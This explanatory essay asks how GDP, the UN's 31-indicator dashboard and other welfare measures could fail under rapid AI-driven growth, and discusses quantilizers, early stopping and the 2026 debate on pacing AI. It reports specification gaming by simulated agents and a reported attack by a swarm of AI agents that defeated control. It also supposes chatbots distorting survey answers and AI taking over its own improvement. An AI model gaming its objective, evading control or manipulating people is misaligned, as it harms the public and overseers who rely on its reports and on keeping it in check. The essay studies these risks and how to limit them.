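None of these methods can detect a change in something that nobody measures. If growth, wages and hours of use all stay within their usual ranges while people get more of their advice from AI systems instead of friends, a range check will find nothing unusual. A check on hours of use would also miss a switch from wanted to compulsive use, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

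Late and revised data make the tests less reliable too. In van Norden's Canadian data, later revisions to quarterly productivity growth varied about as much as the first estimates. His tests found strong signs of a break in early 1999, but these signs disappeared when Canada revised its GDP figures in May 2002. Companies get engagement data much faster, but outsiders may not be able to see it.

Some official bodies have run related checks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published regular updates from a model that estimates whether American productivity is in a period of high or low growth. Its estimates changed a great deal with hindsight. In September 2006, the estimated chance that productivity had been in a low-growth period in early 2006 was well under 10 per cent. By December 2008 it had risen to well over 95 per cent, and 15 months later it was under 60 per cent.

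That model is used to detect changes in productivity growth, not in how productivity relates to people's lives. Similarly, the Census Bureau's survey of AI use shows how quickly businesses adopt AI but not whether GDP still tracks welfare where they do. To check that, a statistical office would have to measure health, time use and satisfaction in the places and industries where AI is spreading, often enough to compare the results with output.

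## Are many indicators safer than one?

Many indicators are usually safer than one, because each addition protects something an optimizer could otherwise sacrifice. But if something essential is missing, a list of 31 can fail as badly as a list of two. A list also gives politicians more figures to choose from and doesn't show whether people are better off overall.

### The UN's dashboard

On 7 May 2026, the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP presented a dashboard, a set of welfare indicators reported side by side rather than merged into one number. *Counting What Counts* (2026), the group's report, proposes 31 indicators to complement GDP, nearly half of them from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

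| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, poverty, women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Young people outside work and education, trust in others, natural assets |

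The expert group warns that AI may cause living standards to stagnate, as they did during the Industrial Revolution. It argues that judging AI only by its contribution to GDP would be "myopic", since AI could raise productivity and cause mass unemployment at the same time. It also expects AI to affect every area of the dashboard and asks statisticians to keep revising the indicators.

Some harms AI might cause would show up on this dashboard. Mass unemployment would raise the rate of underused labour, and chatbots that displaced friends might raise reported loneliness. But no indicator covers compulsive use of technology, or whether citizens can still remove their government. The expert group acknowledges gaps in mental health and digital risk, and says that some human rights violations cannot be reduced to numbers.

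Another weakness is that several of the indicators currently appear two to four years late on average. If output grew by 30 per cent a year, it would nearly triple in four years.

Governments have so far consulted more than they have measured. According to the United Nations (2026), Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators. A discussion paper in September, which drew on more than 160 submissions, reported that some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few and some wanted a single index. Talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia to negotiate a General Assembly resolution.

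Some countries began using sets of indicators long before this. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026) describe the 39 well-being indicators that Iceland introduced and used to inform policy. As former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, they are partly judging their own record, but they also warn that new indicators achieve little unless budgets reflect them. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari think the greatest challenge is getting indicators to shape budgets, since national statistical offices can already assemble much of the data.

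### Three ways to report progress

The Human Development Index, which the UN has published since 1990, combines scores for health, education and income into one number by taking their geometric mean (the cube root of their product). The health score rises from 0 at a life expectancy of 20 years to 1 at 85. The income score rises with the logarithm of income per person, from 0 at $100 to 1 at $75,000.

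These formulas contain trade-offs that few readers notice. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000, one more year of life offsets a fall in income of about $4,800. With a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,500, it offsets a fall of only about $96. Part of this difference is reasonable because $96 matters more to a poor person. But the extra year also offsets a smaller share of income in the poor country, about 6 per cent compared with 10. The expert group calls this equal weighting transparent but essentially arbitrary.

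The index would also be a poor guide to an AI boom in a rich country. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to it, so it would stop responding to income just as incomes rose above their past range.

Britain publishes its measures of national well-being separately, updating 59 every year and seven headline measures every quarter. In September 2026, the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) reported that GDP per head had risen over both the short and long term. Over five years, however, people's ratings of their own health had worsened, and a larger share of young people were outside work, education and training. Readers can see what improved and what didn't, but they must decide whether life in Britain got better overall. The five-year comparison starts during the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes some of the changes hard to interpret.

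Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes an index for monitoring the effects of AI that adjusts GDP for inequality. The formula is

index = (1 − G) × Y/P, divided by the same quantity in 2010,

where Y is real GDP per person, P is the consumer price index and G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has everything. Kandasamy, an independent researcher, finds that the index lagged behind GDP in all seven large economies of the G7, and that the gap widened after 2022 as AI spread. The preprint does not claim that AI caused this.

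Inflation probably explains much of the gap. Real GDP is already adjusted for prices, so dividing it by consumer prices adjusts it twice. With 2 per cent inflation, the index would fall by about 24 per cent over 14 years even if real output and inequality stayed the same. Kandasamy defends the second adjustment by arguing that consumer prices can rise faster than the prices of what a country produces. But correcting for that difference requires dividing by the ratio of the two price indices, not by the whole rise in consumer prices. The reported increase in the American Gini coefficient, from 0.400 to 0.418, lowers the index by only 3 per cent, while the 24.6 per cent rise in American consumer prices between January 2019 and March 2026 lowers it by about 20 per cent.

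A corrected version could still be useful, because it would be easy to calculate and check. But it would still have GDP's other errors. If GDP doubled while people gained little, the index would also double unless inequality changed.

### When the proxy leaves something out

A company or government that optimizes a few indicators can damage whatever they omit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this with a model in which a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the system acting for that person has a goal that depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. The basic argument needs these conditions:

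- The person always wants more of every attribute, and the proxy always rises with the attributes it includes.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- Resources are limited, and reducing one attribute frees resources to increase another.
- The system keeps optimizing until it cannot raise the proxy any further.

If an omitted attribute is above its lowest level, the system can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute, which raises the proxy. The proxy therefore reaches its maximum only when every omitted attribute is at its lowest level.

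Optimizing an incomplete set of indicators is not always disastrous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove under what conditions optimizing any incomplete proxy indefinitely will push the person's utility arbitrarily low. Roughly, this happens when no feasible amount of the measured attributes can make up for losing an omitted one.

In a small example of this effect, three goods share a budget of 12, and welfare is the sum of their square roots. Only the first two goods are measured, so the indicator score is the sum of those two square roots.

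| Amounts of the three goods | Indicator score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first, moving resources to the measured goods raises welfare, because society had too much of the third good. Anyone who observed only this stage would conclude that the score was an excellent guide to welfare. Beyond 4, 4, 4, the score keeps rising while welfare falls, and over 70 per cent of the fall comes from losing the last unit of the third good. A missing indicator is enough to cause this extremal Goodhart effect.

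Real economies may violate the theorem's conditions. Reducing air pollution, for example, may improve many things that no one measures, and in that case optimizing the measured indicators does not make them worse. Total resources can also grow. If AI doubled the budget to 24, amounts of 12, 12 and 0 would give welfare of 6.93, more than any outcome with a budget of 12. The NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also raised doubts about how far the theorem applies to current real-world settings.

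### Adding a third indicator

If statisticians start to measure the third good and weight it correctly, an optimizer will choose 4, 4 and 4, where welfare is highest. In this example, including the third good matters much more than weighting it precisely. If the new indicator gets only half the weight it should, the optimizer will choose about 5.33, 5.33 and 1.33, and welfare will be 5.77. This is 0.23 below the best outcome, compared with a loss of 1.10 when the third good is left out.

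The problem returns if welfare also depends on a fourth good that no indicator measures. If four goods share the budget of 12, the best allocation is 3 of each, which gives welfare of 6.93. An optimizer with indicators for only the first three would choose 4 of each, as was ideal when there were three goods, and none of the fourth. Welfare would then be 6.

How much a longer list helps depends on whether the goods can replace one another. When welfare is a sum of square roots and one of n goods is missing, full optimization achieves a share of the best possible welfare equal to

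√((n − 1)/n).

This is 82 per cent for three goods, 87 per cent for four and 98 per cent for 32. On this assumption, 31 good indicators would leave little to worry about if they missed only one good. But if welfare is a sum of logarithms, it falls without limit as any single good approaches zero, however many others the list includes. A society might replace a lost form of entertainment but have no substitute for political freedom or a habitable climate.

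An indicator can also mislead by rewarding a means instead of an end. The expert group limited its dashboard to outcomes to make it easier to interpret, but the list still includes the share of rural people who live within 2 km of an all-season road. Roads matter because they lead to schools, clinics and jobs, but a government could improve this figure by building roads that few people need. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for a means causes severe misalignment. An optimizer can collect this small reward steadily by staying where it is. Reaching the real goal brings a much larger reward but commits the optimizer to a long period without any, so its average reward is higher if it never pursues the goal.

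### Indicators that fail together

Thirty-one indicators are much less than 31 independent checks if they share the same errors. Suppose every indicator is equally noisy and the errors in each pair have correlation r. The average of all 31 is then only as accurate as the average of

N = 31/(1 + 30r)

indicators with independent errors. N is about 4.4 when r is 0.2, and about 1.9 when r is 0.5.

The indicators on the UN's list share at least two sources of error. Household income, poverty and the value of buildings and machines all depend on price statistics, so failing to measure the prices of new AI services properly could distort all of them. Income shares and the pay gap between men and women are safer, because price errors mostly cancel out of a ratio. Seven of the 31 indicators record what people say they feel or think, including life satisfaction, loneliness, trust and how safe they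 feel at night. An AI system that changed how people answered surveys could move all seven at once. Deaths, birthweights and air pollution would provide a check on these answers.

When two indicators have moved together for decades, an analyst may drop one or use past data to set the weights. Principal component analysis sets them by finding the combination of indicators that captures most of the variation in the data. The expert group warns that such weights can simply reproduce the information already in the data and hide the value judgements behind them. The weights are also only as reliable as the past correlations. If years of schooling and hours with friends had always risen together, dropping the question about friends would lose almost no information while that pattern held. The question would matter most once software began to replace friends.

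### The case for a single number

A government is easier to hold to account for one number than for 31. Even if each of the 31 indicators on the UN's list improved or worsened at random, independently of the others, there would be about a 98.5 per cent chance that at least ten improved. The government could announce those and leave out the rest. An independent statistical office that published the whole list on a fixed date would make this harder, though speeches and headlines would still be selective.

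The Sustainable Development Goals show that a long list of targets can do little to bind governments. World leaders agreed 17 goals and 169 targets in 2015. According to KPBS's *Will even one of the U.N.'s 17 'sustainable development goals' be met* (2026), only 15 per cent of the targets with enough data are on track, and another 15 per cent have fallen below their 2015 level. Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, points out that the leaders who signed the goals then did little to speed up progress, but also that a country can miss a very ambitious target and still make great progress. Because the targets were so demanding and nobody enforced them, the result doesn't prove that fewer indicators would have worked better.

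Using one number also requires people to state their trade-offs. If health improves and pollution gets worse, a dashboard cannot show whether people are better off overall. The finance minister still has to weigh one against the other when dividing the budget, but does so privately. An explicit index lets critics dispute the weights. Jones and Klenow's welfare index has explicit weights, based on assumed preferences. The expert group wanted headline numbers for similar reasons, but its members could not agree on one. They considered household income adjusted for inequality, and a broader index that would also lower a country's score for poor health or environmental quality. The broader index needs weights that reflect people's preferences, many of which researchers have not yet estimated.

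A familiar defence of GDP compares South Korea with Bhutan. South Korea was very poor in 1960, pursued economic growth for decades, and is now a rich country whose people live about as long as any in the world. Bhutan has promoted Gross National Happiness, a framework with nine dimensions, for more than 50 years and is still much poorer. On this view, growth brings most of the things a dashboard of indicators measures, and a government that targets those things directly instead may get less of them.

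Comparing Bhutan with South Korea is a good reminder that poor countries need growth. It is weaker evidence about what governments should measure, because Bhutan is a small, landlocked Himalayan country that would probably have grown more slowly whatever its government measured. South Korea also has one of the world's lowest birth rates and a high suicide rate, neither of which shows up in its GDP. Researchers have already compared GDP with people's lives at both countries' income levels, so neither country provides evidence about an economy far beyond that range.

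GDP's advantages also come partly from habit. *Counting What Counts* attributes GDP's influence to its simplicity and quarterly publication, but also to its place in laws and financial rules. The Point, a website run by the Australia Institute, notes that Australia's treasurer still built his budget speech around GDP growth a week after the UN report appeared.

### Limits that no score can override

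A government can combine a single headline number with minimum levels that must be met whatever the gains elsewhere. In the three-good example, suppose the optimizer's target counts only the first two goods, but it must leave at least 2 units of the third. It will choose 5, 5 and 2, for welfare of 5.89, which is 98 per cent of the best possible. This rule doesn't require anyone to agree on a weight for the third good.

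*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) reports a simulation that supports using such limits. Its index multiplies scores for people's agency, well-being and economic stability, to keep a high score in one from hiding a very low score in another. But when AI agents learned by trial and error to maximize the index, they settled on heavy automation with little redistribution. This scored well without serving the index's purpose, and Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs a separate minimum. The simulation is highly simplified and tests one researcher's own index, so it shows only that merging several indicators does not by itself prevent this kind of failure.

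If a government sets a minimum level too low, an optimizer will push the protected good down to it, as in the example. If it sets many minimum levels high, it may be unable to meet them all and have to choose which to break. Minimum levels also cannot protect something nobody has thought to list. A statistical office could look for such omissions by regularly asking people to describe, in their own words, what has got worse in their lives. It could then add an indicator when many of them describe the same loss.

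## Would slower change keep the indicators trustworthy?

Slower change would keep GDP, engagement and satisfaction more trustworthy, but only if people used the extra time to check whether these measures still tracked welfare. When an economy changes in small steps, people can notice that a measure is failing before much harm is done. But British output grew slowly during the Industrial Revolution, and life expectancy still stagnated for half a century. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies backed slower progress in AI, mainly to give safety research time to catch up.

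### Small steps and slow measurements

The argument for gradual change is that a measure is unlikely to fail badly just beyond its validated range. If each step is short compared with that range, and researchers check welfare before the next one, the range grows along with the economy. King and Zeng's limit on how far two models can disagree supports this, because it shrinks as the distance from the data shrinks. If researchers also know the slope of the relationship at the edge of the range, their prediction for the next step is wrong by at most

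M × h²/2,

where h is the length of the step and M is the fastest rate at which the slope changes. Halving the step therefore cuts this maximum error to a quarter.

Suppose statisticians need three years to measure welfare. At 2 per cent growth, the economy is 6 per cent larger by the time a result appears. At 30 per cent growth, it is 120 per cent larger. The table applies this delay to the earlier example, in which welfare is X − X²/200 and peaks at 50 when X is 100. X starts at 10, and statisticians publish exact welfare figures every year, each three years late.

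| Annual growth of X | Growth during the delay | Years to reach the peak | Actual welfare when the figures first show a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 116 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 33% | 24 | 40.2 |
| 30% | 120% | 9 | −156 |

At 30 per cent growth, the figure published in year 12 would be 49.8, the highest ever, although actual welfare would already be about −38. A careful statistician might worry sooner, because each rise in X adds less welfare than the one before. But real figures are noisy, and nobody knows the shape of the real curve.

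Faster measurement would help as much as slower growth. If results took three months instead of three years, an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would expand by only about 7 per cent before they arrived. But some harms take much longer to appear. The American soldiers who were shorter than their predecessors enlisted many years after conditions in childhood had stunted them. Over 20 years, even growth of 2 per cent a year makes an economy 49 per cent larger.

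Small steps also give less protection against a change in regime, where the relationship between a measure and welfare changes suddenly at some boundary. Even a short step across that boundary can cause a large loss. Going slowly then helps only if people notice the loss soon and can still go back.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimization without knowing where a proxy fails. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which ranks ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10 per cent.

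Let D(a) be the probability that ordinary behaviour produces action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Let H(a) be any harm from the action that the proxy does not count, with H(a) never below zero. The limit on expected harm follows in three steps:

1. The quantilizer drops every action outside the best fraction q and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
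2. Multiplying both sides by H(a) gives Q(a)H(a) ≤ D(a)H(a)/q for every action.
3. Adding up over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common policies, and the one with the highest proxy score causes a harm of 1,000 while the rest cause none. Ordinary behaviour then has an expected harm of 1, while a government that always picks the highest score causes a harm of 1,000. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is 10, and with q = 0.01 it is 100. The government can therefore reduce the expected harm by raising q, without knowing which policy is harmful.

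Carey showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) that the guarantee assumes the proxy's hidden errors are harms. If actions can also have hidden benefits of any size, a quantilizer might avoid exactly the actions that have them, and the only safe option left is to copy ordinary behaviour. GDP may well miss benefits of this kind, since it leaves out most of the value of free goods.

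Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the ordinary actions. Programs that simply maximized the proxy did badly at the real task in all three. One earned its score by leaning forward, and fell over instead of moving along. The quantilizers did better than these programs in every task. But a quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations in only one task, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Most of the improvement over maximizing the proxy seems to have come from staying close to what people do.

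Repeated choices weaken the protection. If a plan consists of n choices, each taken from the best fraction q of options, a particular sequence can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. With q = 0.1 and three choices, the factor is 1,000. The original bound still holds if the harms of separate choices add up, but it can fail when the harm comes from their combination.

### Ordinary actions for a society

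For a government, ordinary actions could be the policies that comparable countries have adopted over the past 50 years, and for a company, the product designs already on sale. A government that followed Taylor's rule would rank past policies by their expected effect on growth and pick one at random from the top tenth. Governments are unlikely to do this literally, but they could count a policy's lack of precedent against it, however much growth their advisers forecast.

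Actions that are normal for a single firm can add up to a change that an economy has never experienced. Many companies have replaced a tenth of their staff with software, but if every company did so in the same year, the result would have no precedent. Any standard based on past behaviour would therefore have to use records of whole economies, and there are far fewer economies than firms to learn from. A familiar action can also become more harmful as conditions change. For example, cutting taxes on machinery may have been safe when machines needed workers, but may be less safe once they do not.

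A strict quantilizer would also never choose anything new, so it would have rejected antibiotics in 1940. A society could relax the rule through a process close to drug regulation, trying a new product or policy on a small scale first and adding it to the list of ordinary actions once its effects on people were known.

### Early stopping

Another method lets optimization begin but stops it before welfare falls. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of this method in small simulated worlds, such as grids where a program earns rewards for reaching certain squares. They trained programs on a proxy reward and measured how they scored on a true reward. In about a fifth of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

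They explain the fall geometrically. At first a program can change its behaviour freely, and a reasonably good proxy leads it towards the true goal. Eventually it runs into a limit on what is possible, as a walker might run into a wall. It can still raise the proxy by moving along the wall, but this direction may lead away from the true goal. The proxy also rises more slowly there, which provides the signal to stop. The rule is to stop when

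(rise in proxy)/(change in behaviour) < s × sin θ,

where s is the rate at which the proxy would rise with no limits in the way, and θ is the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true goal. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy is rising at half its unobstructed rate. If θ is 6 degrees, training continues until the proxy is rising at about a tenth of that rate.

The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it was so cautious that it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It also offers no guarantee if the angle θ is set too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. For language models, Gui and colleagues later used checked answers to decide more directly how many answers a model should choose from.

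Nobody has estimated this angle for GDP and welfare. The high correlation between them across countries can't supply it, because data from existing countries provides little evidence about the directions in which AI could push an economy. The rule still suggests that growth deserves more suspicion if each extra per cent requires a larger upheaval in how people live. But AI optimization might also find a path on which the proxy rises quickly while welfare falls, and this warning sign would not appear.

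### Polanyi on enclosure

Karl Polanyi gave a different reason for going slowly in *The Great Transformation* (1944). Under the Tudors, English landlords fenced off fields and common land, often to graze sheep, because wool paid better than grain. Villagers lost their homes and livelihoods. The Crown repeatedly passed laws against these enclosures, but landlords kept enclosing land, and many historians concluded that the laws had failed.

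Polanyi disagreed. He accepted that enclosure made land more productive and that the Crown could not have stopped it, but he thought the laws delayed it, which gave people time to find other work. In his view, governments often cannot choose the direction of economic change but can affect its speed, and whether displaced people can adapt may depend on that speed.

Suppose people work in a trade for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread. If machines take over the trade over 40 years, it can disappear through retirement alone. If they take only 4 years, a tenth of the workers retire in time and the rest lose their jobs. Total output might end up the same in both cases.

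Polanyi could not measure what would have happened without the Tudor laws, and historians dispute how well the Crown enforced them. He argued that slower change gives people time to adapt, whereas the case for small steps is that they give people time to learn whether a measure still works. A slow transition could provide both, but to use that time a government would need retraining and income support for displaced workers, and health and time-use studies to check the statistics.

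### The debate on pace in 2026

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the letter asks for preparation for a slowdown but does not call for one now.

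Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a recent attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents showed how badly control could fail. He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
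- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He did not propose to halt training. He thinks an earlier call for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay, but that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The US government has nevertheless delayed some models. Fortune reports that export controls made two Anthropic models unavailable for several weeks, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI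 to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He again argued that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had published an accord that recommended similar steps and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. In December, thezvi objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead the industry encourages other companies to race too.

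These proposals would slow the development of AI, but not necessarily economic change. Most American firms did not yet use AI in July 2026, so existing models could transform many workplaces even if nobody trained a better one. An extra year or two is also shorter than the three-year measurement delay in the example. Conversely, a government could limit how quickly companies introduce AI products to the public without slowing research.

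### Policies that wait for a trigger

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Trammell has suggested that such institutions could keep up by passing laws in advance that take effect only when an index crosses a set threshold.

His example is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, that starts to grow only if owners of capital receive more than 80 per cent of national income. People who expect AI to destroy wages would get the protection they want, and sceptics could agree to the law because they expect it never to take effect. Trammell thinks rules for dangerous AI could work the same way, with an index of AI capabilities as the trigger.

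The plan then depends on which index triggers the payments. GDP growth would be a poor choice, because in one of Trammell's models it stays constant however much machines can produce. The share of income that goes to capital measures the problem more directly, but it could trigger the payments too late. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American income, so their share would have to fall by two-thirds before the payments began, and wages might hold up until shortly before they collapse. It would be safer to start payments when capital's share reached 50 per cent and raise them in stages.

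A trigger also gives people a reason to manipulate its index. If crossing the line meant higher taxes on capital, company owners could try to avoid this by paying themselves large salaries, which would count as income from work. Lawmakers could make this harder by using two or three indices with different weaknesses and letting any of them start the policy, though this would cause more false alarms.

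### The cost of waiting

Delay would also mean more deaths if AI's benefits are real. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. In the quadratic example, a society that grows by 2 per cent a year takes 116 years to reach its highest possible welfare, while one that grows by 30 per cent a year could reach it in 9 years and then stop growing, if it knew where that point was.

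One reply is to go slowly only where nobody can measure the benefit directly. A cancer drug trial counts how many patients survive, so regulators can judge whether the drug works without relying on a distant proxy. AI could speed up the search for such drugs without making that check less reliable. A companion app can be sold without a comparable test. Waiting a year for evidence about its effect on loneliness would delay some comfort, but would do much less harm than delaying a cure by a year.

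### Rivals who do not slow down

No AI company believes it can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Countries face the same problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that even Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wants tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which could make an agreement with China harder to reach.

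Embedded evaluators would help if they could show each company that the others were keeping their promises. Rivalry is a weaker reason to rush some products than others. A country that fell behind in military AI might be in danger. But a country that tested engagement-seeking apps on a few thousand volunteers before a national release would lose little except some companies' early profits. Slowing the automation of work falls in between, because it could make a country's exports more expensive.

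### Losses too small to notice

Change can be slow enough that nobody objects to any single step. Suppose officials treat a fall in welfare of up to 1 per cent between checks as measurement error. After 50 falls of 1 per cent, welfare would be about 39 per cent lower, and officials would have dismissed every fall as error. Gradual disempowerment could happen this way. Officials can guard against it by also comparing each result with a fixed starting year, though by then people may have forgotten what they lost or come to value it less.

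Slower change gives no protection if the checks along the way rely on the measure that is failing. If chatbots gradually taught people to expect less from life, satisfaction surveys could show steady contentment at every check. The checks also need evidence that is hard for chatbots to influence, such as deaths, illness and records of how people spend their time.

Britain's history gives a reason not to rely on slow change alone. Output per worker grew by about 1 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, far below the rates in forecasts of explosive growth. Yet officials had death records for more than 30 years before the health of the large towns began to improve steadily.
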